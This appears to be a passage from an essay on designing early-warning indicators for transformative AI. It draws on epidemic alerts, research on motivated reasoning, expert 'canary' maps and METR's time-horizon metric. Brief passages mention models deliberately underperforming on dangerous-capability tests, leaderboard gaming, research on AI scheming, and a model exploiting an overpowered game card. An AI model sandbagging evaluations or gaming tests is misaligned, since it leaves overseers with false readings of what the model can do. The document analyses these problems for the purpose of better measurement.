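An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the new rules in 2026. In April, four health workers died within four days in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town. Kapila (2026), in *DRC's Ebola Lessons*, calls this the classic sign of a haemorrhagic fever, because malaria and typhoid kill patients but rarely the people who nurse them. These deaths are a good example of a valid indicator, although Kapila is writing with hindsight. WHO received an alert on 5 May. *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* reports that a laboratory confirmed the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer cause of Ebola, ten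 days later, and that several streams of warning signs were already active in the meantime. The choice of instrument also mattered. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) warns that GeneXpert, a common testing machine, cannot detect this virus.

Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May, two days after the laboratory result. In remarks published by WHO (2026), he said that no Director-General had ever declared one before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, including on his judgment that this was not a pandemic emergency. WHO took 12 days this time, compared with about four and a half months for Ebola in 2014 and 30 days for COVID-19.

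The faster warning did not stop the epidemic. By May WHO had released only $3.9 million from its emergency fund. International pledges reached nearly $3 billion after an appeal in September, when the country already had thousands of cases. By mid-November WHO (2026) was reporting more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. War, displacement and the lack of an approved vaccine would have made this outbreak hard to control anyway, but WHO also blames cuts in foreign aid. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the American aid agency USAID in 2025 also weakened detection.

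The new tier may have made the existing declaration seem less serious. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* described the declaration as WHO's second-highest level of alert, but a year earlier it would have been the highest. Adding a level to the top of a scale lowers the rank of every level below it, though there is no evidence that donors gave less for this reason.

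### The prevention paradox

The outbreak also reached Uganda, which postponed a religious festival that can draw two million people. Uganda declared its outbreak over on 27 August after 20 confirmed cases, while the Congo had 7,890 by 23 September, according to *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*. If the virus had appeared only in Uganda, many people would now be asking why the government had postponed a festival over 20 cases.

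A warning that leads to successful action looks false afterwards, a problem known as the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase in 1981 for a different problem, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. The newer sense spread during COVID-19, when the German virologist Christian Drosten used it to answer people who cited half-empty intensive care wards as proof that Germany had overreacted.

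The more disasters a response averts, the less accurate the warnings appear, and the effect can be large. Suppose an office issues ten warnings, eight of them correct, and the response averts six of the eight disasters. The public sees ten warnings and two disasters, and concludes that 80 percent of the warnings were false, when the real figure is 20 percent.

Anyone whose warning was wrong can also claim that the response prevented the disaster. Vaccination did not prevent a swine flu pandemic in 1976, because the virus had disappeared months before the first injection. To tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm, observers need some idea of what would have happened without the response. Uganda can be compared with the Congo, but only roughly, because most of Uganda's cases were imported and it was not fighting a war in the affected area. An office that issues a warning can also publish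 what it expects to see if nobody acts and which intermediate signs should change if people do. A forecast written down beforehand is more persuasive than a claim of success made later. With transformative AI, there would be no second world without the response to compare, so observers would have to rely mostly on the written forecast.

### An index that ranked the wrong countries first

A country's measured capacity to respond to an epidemic can be a poor guide to how it will fare, even though capacity ought to be easier to measure than the danger itself. In October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with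 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The United States went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, and Britain also did badly. An early analysis by Aitken and colleagues in 2020 found that higher scores were associated with more cases and deaths, not fewer.

The index's developers replied that they had measured capacities, which help only if leaders use them. They noted that the average score was about 40, that they had called no country fully prepared, and that the United States had scored poorly on access to health care and on public confidence in government. They also pointed out that raw death tolls make rich countries look worse, because those countries have older populations and count their dead more completely. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo (who had helped to lead the index) and colleagues adjusted for age and under-reporting, and found that higher scores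 were associated with fewer excess deaths. The United States still did much worse than its score implied.

The statistical reply refutes the claim that preparedness made things worse, but it does not show that the ranking predicts performance. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries also adjusted for such differences and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, although countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The index drew on public documents, which are better evidence that a plan exists than that anyone will follow it. An AI readiness index that counted laws, institutes and published safety policies would have the same weakness. Its designers should say beforehand which outcomes would prove it wrong.

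### Interests, definitions and grades

WHO could have avoided much of its trouble in 2009 by publishing its advisers' names and interests before they advised. The conflicts would have remained, but critics could not have presented them as something they had uncovered. The same applies to anyone who judges an AI indicator, especially companies that measure their own systems.

A rule against redefining terms during a crisis is harder to keep in AI than in epidemiology, because AI systems outgrow their tests and designers will have to replace old measures. They can do this without inviting suspicion if they announce each change and its reason in advance, run the old and new measures side by side for a while, and change nothing during an alert. WHO's edit in May 2009 broke all three conditions, though it may well have made the organization's website more accurate.

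Grades are better than a single switch because they let people take modest precautions early, such as the vaccine stockpile Alexander wanted. But H1N1 shows that a graded scale can fail as badly as a switch if it measures the wrong thing. WHO later developed a separate assessment of severity, so that a mild virus could spread everywhere without implying a catastrophe. A scale for AI would likewise have to measure what the systems can do separately from how widely people use them, since either can rise a lot without the other.

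## How people dismiss a warning they do not want to hear

A well-designed alert scale will still fail if the people who have to act on it find reasons to reject its readings. Psychologists have studied this kind of rejection experimentally for decades, and they disagree about how much of it is wishful thinking and how much is ordinary distrust. The answer matters to designers of AI indicators because they can reduce distrust, for instance by having someone else take the measurement, but can do very little about wishful thinking.

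### People need an excuse

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the early experiments and concluded that people can believe what they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer. To build that case, they search their memory for supporting facts and rules, without noticing that the search is one-sided.

In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious.

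In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that executions deter crime and another suggesting that they do not. People criticised the methods of whichever study they disagreed with, complaining about small samples or missing controls, and ended up further apart than they had started. But the experimenters had supplied lists of criticisms. After reading a single study, and before seeing any list, participants on both sides had moved towards its conclusion. Kunda takes this as a sign that people accept unwelcome evidence when they cannot refute it. It also suggests that the public would dismiss a warning more readily if someone supplied refutations.

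Kunda acknowledges that people's prior beliefs, rather than their wishes, could explain many of these results. Someone who already has good reason to think that executions deter crime should find a contrary study less plausible, whatever they wish were true. The caffeine experiment controls for this better than most, since men and women presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine.

In an experiment described in Kunda's review, Philip Tetlock found that people judged evidence with less bias if he told them before they saw it that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Telling them afterwards had no effect. This gives some support for agreeing with sceptics in advance what a reading would mean, although the participants were judging the suspect in an imaginary murder trial, which is very different from regulating an industry. Accountability can also make judgments worse.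 In another of Tetlock's experiments, it led people to give weight to irrelevant details.

### Politics and arithmetic

Dan Kahan and colleagues ran a well-known experiment on group loyalty and first circulated the results in 2013. They showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to have done harm, since 75 percent of the users got better, compared with 84 percent of the others. Many people conclude that the cream works because they see that 223 is the largest number.

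Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers usually solved the skin-cream problem. On the gun problem, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan argues that one person's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy but may lose them friends, so clever people use their reasoning skills to stay in good standing with their group.

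That finding would imply that explaining an indicator's statistics more fully mostly helps its ablest opponents, but later studies have cast doubt on it. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that numerate people were more biased, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. In *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) reported the more hopeful result that Democrats and Republicans read a graph of Arctic sea ice more accurately after exchanging estimates with no party symbols in view, but a 2024 attempt to replicate the study failed.

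### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, had Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a proposed policy. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), only 22 percent of Republicans accepted the figure when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, but 55 percent did when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers. Supporters of gun control likewise played down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

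The difference among Republicans is large, but each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants, so once they are split by party and policy, each percentage is probably based on only a few dozen people. Larger surveys are consistent with the idea but don't prove it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy in both parties, and noted that opposition to the policy might be reducing belief in climate change.

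Solution aversion complicates the design of an AI indicator. There are good reasons to attach a response to each alert level beforehand, as officials did at Pinatubo. But if everyone knows that passing 80 percent will halt the training of new models, people who would lose money from a halt have a reason to attack the 80 percent figure. The designer could reduce the problem by letting one body set the level and another choose the response, and by including responses that opponents of regulation would like, such as spending more on cyber defence. Neither step would help much with a company whose whole business is at stake.

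### Distrust can look the same

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change could also be explained by distrust of the source. A conservative who sincerely wants the right answer, but thinks that climate scientists lean left, will give their findings little weight. Someone protecting a belief would respond the same way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to show him welcome findings from the same scientists. If he merely distrusts them, he should discount those findings too.

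On this account, changing who delivers a warning is easier than changing how people respond to it. American survey respondents were most likely to accept the scientific consensus on climate change when the correction came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest. An AI company would have the same advantage if it reported an alarming reading just before asking for lighter regulation, though it seems unlikely that one would.

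Correcting a mistaken belief is also less likely to strengthen it than people once thought. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a "backfire effect" in 2010, when some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had not. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people and found no correction that reliably backfired. People usually moved towards the facts. But more accurate beliefs may not change what people want done. In a joint study of the 2016 American election, the four researchers found that corrections improved the factual beliefs of Donald Trump's supporters but did not make them like him any less.

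### Doubt as a business

People who want to dismiss a warning have to find their own excuses unless an industry supplies them. In December 1953 the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to discuss new research linking smoking to cancer, and hired a public relations firm. In a statement published the next month in more than 400 newspapers, they promised to pay for research and pointed out that lung cancer had many possible causes. Both the promise and the point about causes were defensible, and neither required anyone to deny the danger outright. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 description of the strategy.

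In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the same methods, and some of the same people, from the tobacco debate to the climate debate. The companies demanded more certainty than science usually provides. They paid for research into other causes, which produced real papers that their lawyers could cite. They promoted a few dissenting experts until journalists felt obliged to quote both sides. When a finding was hard to dispute, they attacked the scientist who had published it. In 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had once distributed research money for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, accused the climate scientist Benjamin Santer and his colleagues of corrupting an international report by editing a chapter after a meeting had approved it. The editing followed the rules, but it looked bad to anyone who did not know them, as did WHO's change to its website in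 2009.

Organised doubt differs from honest doubt in that its sponsors privately believe the evidence they dispute. In 1995 an industry group that publicly questioned climate science circulated an internal draft stating that the greenhouse effect was well established. Outsiders seldom see such documents until decades later, in court, so the accusation of bad faith is easy to abuse. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. This is ordinary lobbying, but it would resemble the tobacco campaign if the fund's backers were also paying for research to discredit measurements they privately believed.

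### Five objections to AI warnings

Each of the usual objections to AI warnings is sound in some circumstances, so a designer should try to answer them rather than discredit the people who raise them.

The most common way to dismiss a warning is to call it marketing. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, replied that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing. A product that might end the world sounds valuable to investors, recruits and legislators, and Trent notes that seven months earlier the company had dropped its own firm commitment to pause. He concedes that swarms of AI agents able to write exploits and hide are a real security problem. His suspicion is reasonable when only the company can check the claim, but it doesn't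 apply to a measurement that outsiders can repeat. Publishing on a fixed schedule would also help, because a firm that was only advertising would prefer to skip the quarters in which nothing happened.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a related complaint in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, in this case by asking for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Trent makes the argument in detail, pointing out that a $100 million training run is trivial for Anthropic and could ruin a startup. Rules that apply only above such a sum would exempt most startups but burden one that was about to catch up. The objection can therefore be a good one against a particular law, but it does not show that the reading behind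 the law is wrong, and someone who treats it as if it did is showing solution aversion. A designer could invite small companies and developers of freely downloadable models to help choose the threshold, and could bar the body that takes the measurements from drafting laws.

People who dismiss a warning because they think the company gamed the test are sometimes right. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model was near the top of LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked far lower. A warning based on the first score would have been a false alarm. A company could also lower a score by training its model to do badly on dangerous tasks. An outside tester can guard against both problems by keeping the questions secret,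 choosing which version to test, and reporting every attempt instead of only the best one.

Another objection, from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that passing the bar exam shows that a model knows the law, but lawyers spend their days on work that is much harder to put into an exam. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found evidence of this kind of gap in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI has since improved so much that this figure is out of date, but the objection still applies to any indicator that uses only tidy problems with known answers. To address it, a designer can take tasks from people's actual jobs, have experts grade the results without knowing who did the work, and ask the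 objector which jobs would count.

The last objection is that passing the test was never the real goal. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy and that AI systems failed at for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on it, and François Chollet, who created the test, said that this did not amount to general intelligence. In March 2025 he released a harder set, on which the leading models scored only a few percent. Chollet can answer the charge that he moved the goalposts, because he was working on the harder set before o3's result came in and already held that AGI would have arrived when nobody could invent puzzles that were easy for people and hard for machines. A sceptic who announces a test's limits only after a model has passed it deserves less patience. The designer should write down what crossing a threshold would and would not show, and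 name the next test before any model passes the current one.

### Motivated alarm

People can also accept a warning too easily because they like what it implies. Bangor Daily News (2014) describes the break-in experiment this way, reporting that liberals worried much more about intruders when they read that gun control would reduce the violence. Comparing two remedies cannot show whether the unwelcome one lowered people's concern or the welcome one raised it, though probably both happen.

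Researchers can be biased too. In July 2025 a group led by Christopher Summerfield at the UK AI Security Institute compared studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied heavily on anecdotes and read human abilities into what they saw, and Summerfield's group thought some work on scheming was repeating those mistakes. The group criticised the methods of that work but did not show that scheming was impossible.

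Ordinary voters may also have motives for what they believe about AI. Big majorities of voters in the 2026 American midterm elections opposed building data centers in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters who dread the noise and the electricity bills have a reason to welcome bad news about AI in general, although nobody seems to have tested whether this affects what people believe about extinction.

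An indicator should therefore be as hard to trigger without cause as it is to dismiss. The body in charge could publish low readings as prominently as high ones. It could also ask people who are already alarmed what result would reassure them, just as it asks sceptics what would worry them.

### Belief without pressure

Most Americans do not think warnings about AI are nonsense, which makes this problem less urgent. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September. In it, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans,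 and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

The September warnings may not have changed public opinion much. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent already held that view in February. The polls are not strictly comparable, since 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure, but most of those with an opinion already thought AI was advancing too quickly.

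Survey answers about extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a survey from October 2025 in which 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer, in which 27 percent thought extinction was likely. The share of people who expect extinction is unlikely to have halved in eight months. People probably have no settled estimate and give whatever answer the wording suggests.

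Voters' beliefs about AI have little effect on their politics. Only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left it off. In November, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters put the economy first and about three in ten the state of democracy. The Argument's headline is unfair to those who left AI off, because someone who can name only two issues may still care about a third. They may also see nobody to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

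Nor do people seem to be holding back because they dislike the remedy. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent would not. Many more, 74 percent, have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a strong argument for keeping those leaders out of the announcement of any reading.

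So the main obstacle for now is that belief produces no pressure to act. Disbelief may also become an obstacle, because concern about AI is becoming partisan. In data that Clearer Thinking collected in October 2025, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that worry among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it stayed at about 45 percent. If the gap keeps growing, Americans may come to judge an indicator by which party supports it, so it would be better to agree on one soon.

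The few officials who would have to respond to a warning may have their own reasons for not acting. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Someone with that view can believe every reading an indicator produces and still oppose slowing down. A higher reading might even strengthen their opposition, since falling behind would seem worse as AI becomes more powerful.

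## Choosing what to measure

No measure will persuade an official who accepts every reading and still refuses to slow down. The choice of measure matters more for people who are unsure whether transformative AI is close. Few researchers have tried to work out which measures should persuade them.

### What the field lacks

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the research organisation RAND reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, trends in computing power and scenario studies. Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers checked it. The review found a lack of real-time indicators and problems with existing measurements. Public tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning the leading models all score near the top and the test can no longer separate them. Annual assessments are too slow, as shown by the International AI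 Safety Report, which came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the year ended.

RAND also rated existing signals by how consistent and independent they are. Trends in computing power and investment rated highest, while forecasts of particular years or of economic effects rated lowest. But investment reflects what investors expect, so it would look much the same for a while even if they turned out to be wrong.

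The review expresses caution about "trip wires", thresholds that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years without dramatic changes in policy. But nobody had agreed beforehand what those results would mean, so they are poor evidence about thresholds agreed in advance. The review itself names two results that should make planners rethink the assumption that advanced AI is far off: AI completing several-week software projects unaided, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

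### Drawing a map of milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for choosing what to watch. They complained that expert surveys produced dates but no signs to look for, while projects that tracked AI progress measured many things without identifying which mattered most. They called their warning signs canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

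The organisers first choose an event to warn about, then ask experts to name milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking each expert only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher knows what today's methods fail at, but has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. Overcoming each of these limitations becomes a milestone. The organisers can collect the first list through interviews, then survey a larger group to see which milestones most experts accept.

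Next the experts draw a causal map. An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. The experts can each draw a map and merge them through discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, they choose which milestones to use as canaries. A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important. Bottlenecks are safer to rely on, because an event that can be reached by another route can arrive without the canary and be missed. They suggest a low bar for inclusion because they would rather watch a few canaries that turn out to mean nothing than overlook one that matters.

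One of their two examples was the manipulation of elections. They would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. One likely answer in 2021 was that voters stopped talking once they realised they were chatting with a bot. Language experts would then map the skills a convincing bot needs, and might choose sentiment analysis, the ability to detect feelings in text, as a canary. This plan is weak because the people who know most about manipulating voters have good reasons not to explain it to researchers.

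The other example was high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities that paid work requires. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields, who named more than thirty limitations of machine learning, from poor grammar to a lack of conscious perception. The two authors then drew the map themselves, without the group deliberation that they consider the main value of the method, and they describe the map as far from definitive.

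They used their map to identify three canaries. Variable binding is the ability to attach a symbol to something learned and reuse it, as algebra does with *x*. They thought it supported grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge and later retrieve and revise it. An agent needs it, for example, to work out which of its past actions led to a much later reward. Positing unobservables means reasoning about things one cannot see, such as another person's intentions. They expected it to lead to reasoning about causes.

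### The canaries five years on

AI systems can now reason mathematically. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98 percent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. If Cremer and Whittlestone's map was right, AI systems must have acquired variable binding earlier, but the map included no test for it, so nobody could have used it as a warning.

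ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model invented a compact notation for each game, for example using a letter for the player's position, and planned its moves with it. In hindsight, that looks like variable binding, and working out hidden rules looks like positing unobservables. But ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, so it is still hard to say when either ability appeared.

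Flexible memory is easier to track because several groups now test whether AI learns from experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested three leading models on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game. The models played up to 30 times while keeping notes, but they did not improve and scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Later that year, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially, over ten playthroughs.

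Other tests show less progress. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges 120 professional tasks as five-level ladders, in which later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system finished only 23.3 percent of the ladders. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that agents usually did better when they worked through tasks in sequence, but struggled to turn the experience into skills they could use elsewhere. But ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which lets agents work on a task for at least 12 hours, found that agents' learning speed doubled roughly every three months from one generation of models to the next.

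Flexible memory seems to be arriving now, so anyone who takes the map seriously has reason to pay attention, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Cremer and Whittlestone drew an arrow from flexible memory to continual learning, but the tests that might detect flexible memory are themselves tests of continual learning, so it may give no lead time. Second, they drew an arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning, but OpenAI's o3 did well on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which plausibly require analogies, a year and a half before Epoch AI found no learning from practice. Either that arrow was wrong, or the memory a model has within a single session was enough for analogical reasoning.

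The authors foresaw some of this. They warned that milestones might overlap and that the rest could follow very quickly once a canary was reached, and they said future maps should include time estimates. They also worried that a good map would show developers what to work on next.

### How far a signal should move someone

A signal is strong evidence that transformative AI is near if it is much more common when that is true than when it is not. The likelihood ratio, which measures this, is the probability of seeing the signal if transformative AI is near divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. "Near" needs a definition, such as within five years.

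Suppose a signal appears in 80 percent of the worlds where transformative AI is near and 20 percent of those where it is not. The signal is 4 times as likely in the first case, so seeing it multiplies the odds that transformative AI is near by 4. Someone who began at 20 percent had odds of 1 to 4, which become 4 to 4, or 50 percent. Someone who began at 2 percent had odds of 1 to 49, which become 4 to 49, or about 7.5 percent.

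| Belief beforehand | If the signal appears | If it does not | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | 4 |
| 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 49 |

Both people have read the same signal correctly, and one of them still thinks the change is very unlikely. The sceptic has shown no bias. She would be dismissing the evidence because she disliked its implications if she had set the likelihood ratio at 4 before the reading and lowered it to 1 afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a similar problem with models that forecast AI from computing power, which may barely change the views of people who start from different beliefs about the main quantities.

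A signal needs a likelihood ratio of 49 to move a sceptic from 2 percent to 50 percent, which is hard to achieve. If it appeared in 80 percent of the cases where transformative AI is near, it would have to appear in fewer than 2 percent of the others. Three weaker signals with a ratio of 4 each would be enough, since their ratios multiply to 64, but only if they are independent. Measures of AI rarely are, because one better model can raise every test score at once. A sceptic who counts those scores as a single signal with a ratio of 4 is right to stay at 7.5 percent.

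The figures of 80 and 20 percent are invented, and nobody has past cases from which to calculate real ones. The history of benchmarks gives a rough idea of how often a signal appears without anything dramatic happening soon after. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, the scores of the best-known models rose from about 43 percent in 2020 to 86 percent in 2023. In another exercise that RAND describes, both AI experts and skilled general forecasters underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark. A sceptic can fairly conclude that test scores rise quickly whether or not the world is about to change, though someone more worried can answer that the change may still be coming.

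### Signals a sceptic does not expect

Persuading someone who starts with a probability of 2 percent requires a result that she expects not to see. If she expects AI to keep passing exams without changing much else, another passed exam has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for her, however impressive the score. If she thinks models only recombine their training data, she should be surprised to see one master an unfamiliar game through practice.

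Before launching its game-based benchmark ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and predicted that AI would continue to need more moves than people, even in games it solved. GPT-6 Astra then used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that its prediction was wrong and called the result a step change in capabilities. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove a model was AGI, and it did not call GPT-6 Astra AGI.

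Astra achieved this when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, with a best score of 99.9 percent. When it could carry forward only its own written notes, its best score was 62.7 percent. A less candid organisation could have cited the lower score to deny that the result counted. A sceptic who predicts that something will not happen should therefore specify the conditions under which it would count as having happened.

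A good indicator has to be likely to appear if transformative AI is near, as well as surprising otherwise. Suppose a robot has a 2 percent chance of winning Wimbledon if transformative AI is near and a 0.1 percent chance if it is not. A win is 20 times as likely in the first case, so it should count as strong evidence, even to a sceptic. But even if transformative AI is near, there is a 98 percent chance that no robot wins, and anyone waiting for a win would then get no warning.

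### Scoring the candidates

A designer can compare possible measures by how early they change, how closely they are linked to transformative AI, how hard they are to fake, who holds the data, and whether a layperson can understand them.

Faking weakens even a true signal. If companies fake the signal with a ratio of 4 in half of the cases where it would otherwise be absent, it will appear in 90 percent of the near worlds and 60 percent of the others. The ratio then falls to 1.5, and someone who began at 20 percent moves only to about 27 percent. Scores can also mislead without any dishonesty. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned.

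A model's hidden ability to learn can be just as hard to distinguish from a better starting point. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) therefore builds its tasks around patterns that a model cannot know from training, so a stronger model can raise its score only by learning.

The table scores one measure of capability, one of research automation and one of the economy. A 2 means no serious problem, a 1 means a problem a designer can work around, and a 0 means the measure fails on that point unless someone redesigns it. The scores are judgments, and others may reasonably score differently.

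| | Time horizon: how long a task AI can complete | Share of AI research done by AI | Output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 2: rises before most firms use the model | 2: rises inside AI companies first | 0: rises after firms have changed how they work |
| Link to the outcome | 1: test tasks are tidier than jobs | 1: may only keep progress at its usual pace | 2: close to the outcome itself |
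| Cost of faking | 1: companies can train for the test | 0: companies can split or relabel work | 2: would take thousands of firms |
| Who holds the data | 1: outsiders need permission to test unreleased models | 0: the companies | 2: public statistics offices |
| Can a layperson grasp it? | 2: "a five-hour job" | 1: simple, but a share of what? | 1: familiar, but important changes look small |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

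Models can score highly on capability tests and still fall well short at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index.

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. Time horizon and output per hour both total 7, but output per hour cannot warn anyone in time. The share of research done by AI has the lowest total, yet RAND considers AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. An auditor with access to the companies' records could improve both of the research share's zeros, but could not remove the delay in output per hour, because productivity rises only after firms have changed how they work. Until an auditor has that access, time horizon is the better starting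 point, because it has no zeros.

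## Using tests of what AI systems can do

Besides time horizon, researchers follow what AI systems can do with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. All three show rapid progress, but the date when it sped up differs between them. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 on the ECI and to October 2024 on time horizons, whereas OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster only in February 2026.

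### Time horizon

METR introduced time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025). It assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. It then gave the tasks to 13 AI models and scored their answers automatically.

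For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which in 2025 was about one-fifth as long. On a curve with that ratio, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 50 minutes has an 80 percent chance of success on a ten-minute task, about 36 percent on a 100-minute task, and 20 percent on a task of just over four hours.

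Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of roughly fifty minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The researchers calculated that if this trend continued, AI would be able to do month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031.

Progress has been faster since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, and puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. On METR's old set of tasks, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days, or roughly fivefold growth a year. METR attributes the difference to the new tasks, which probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

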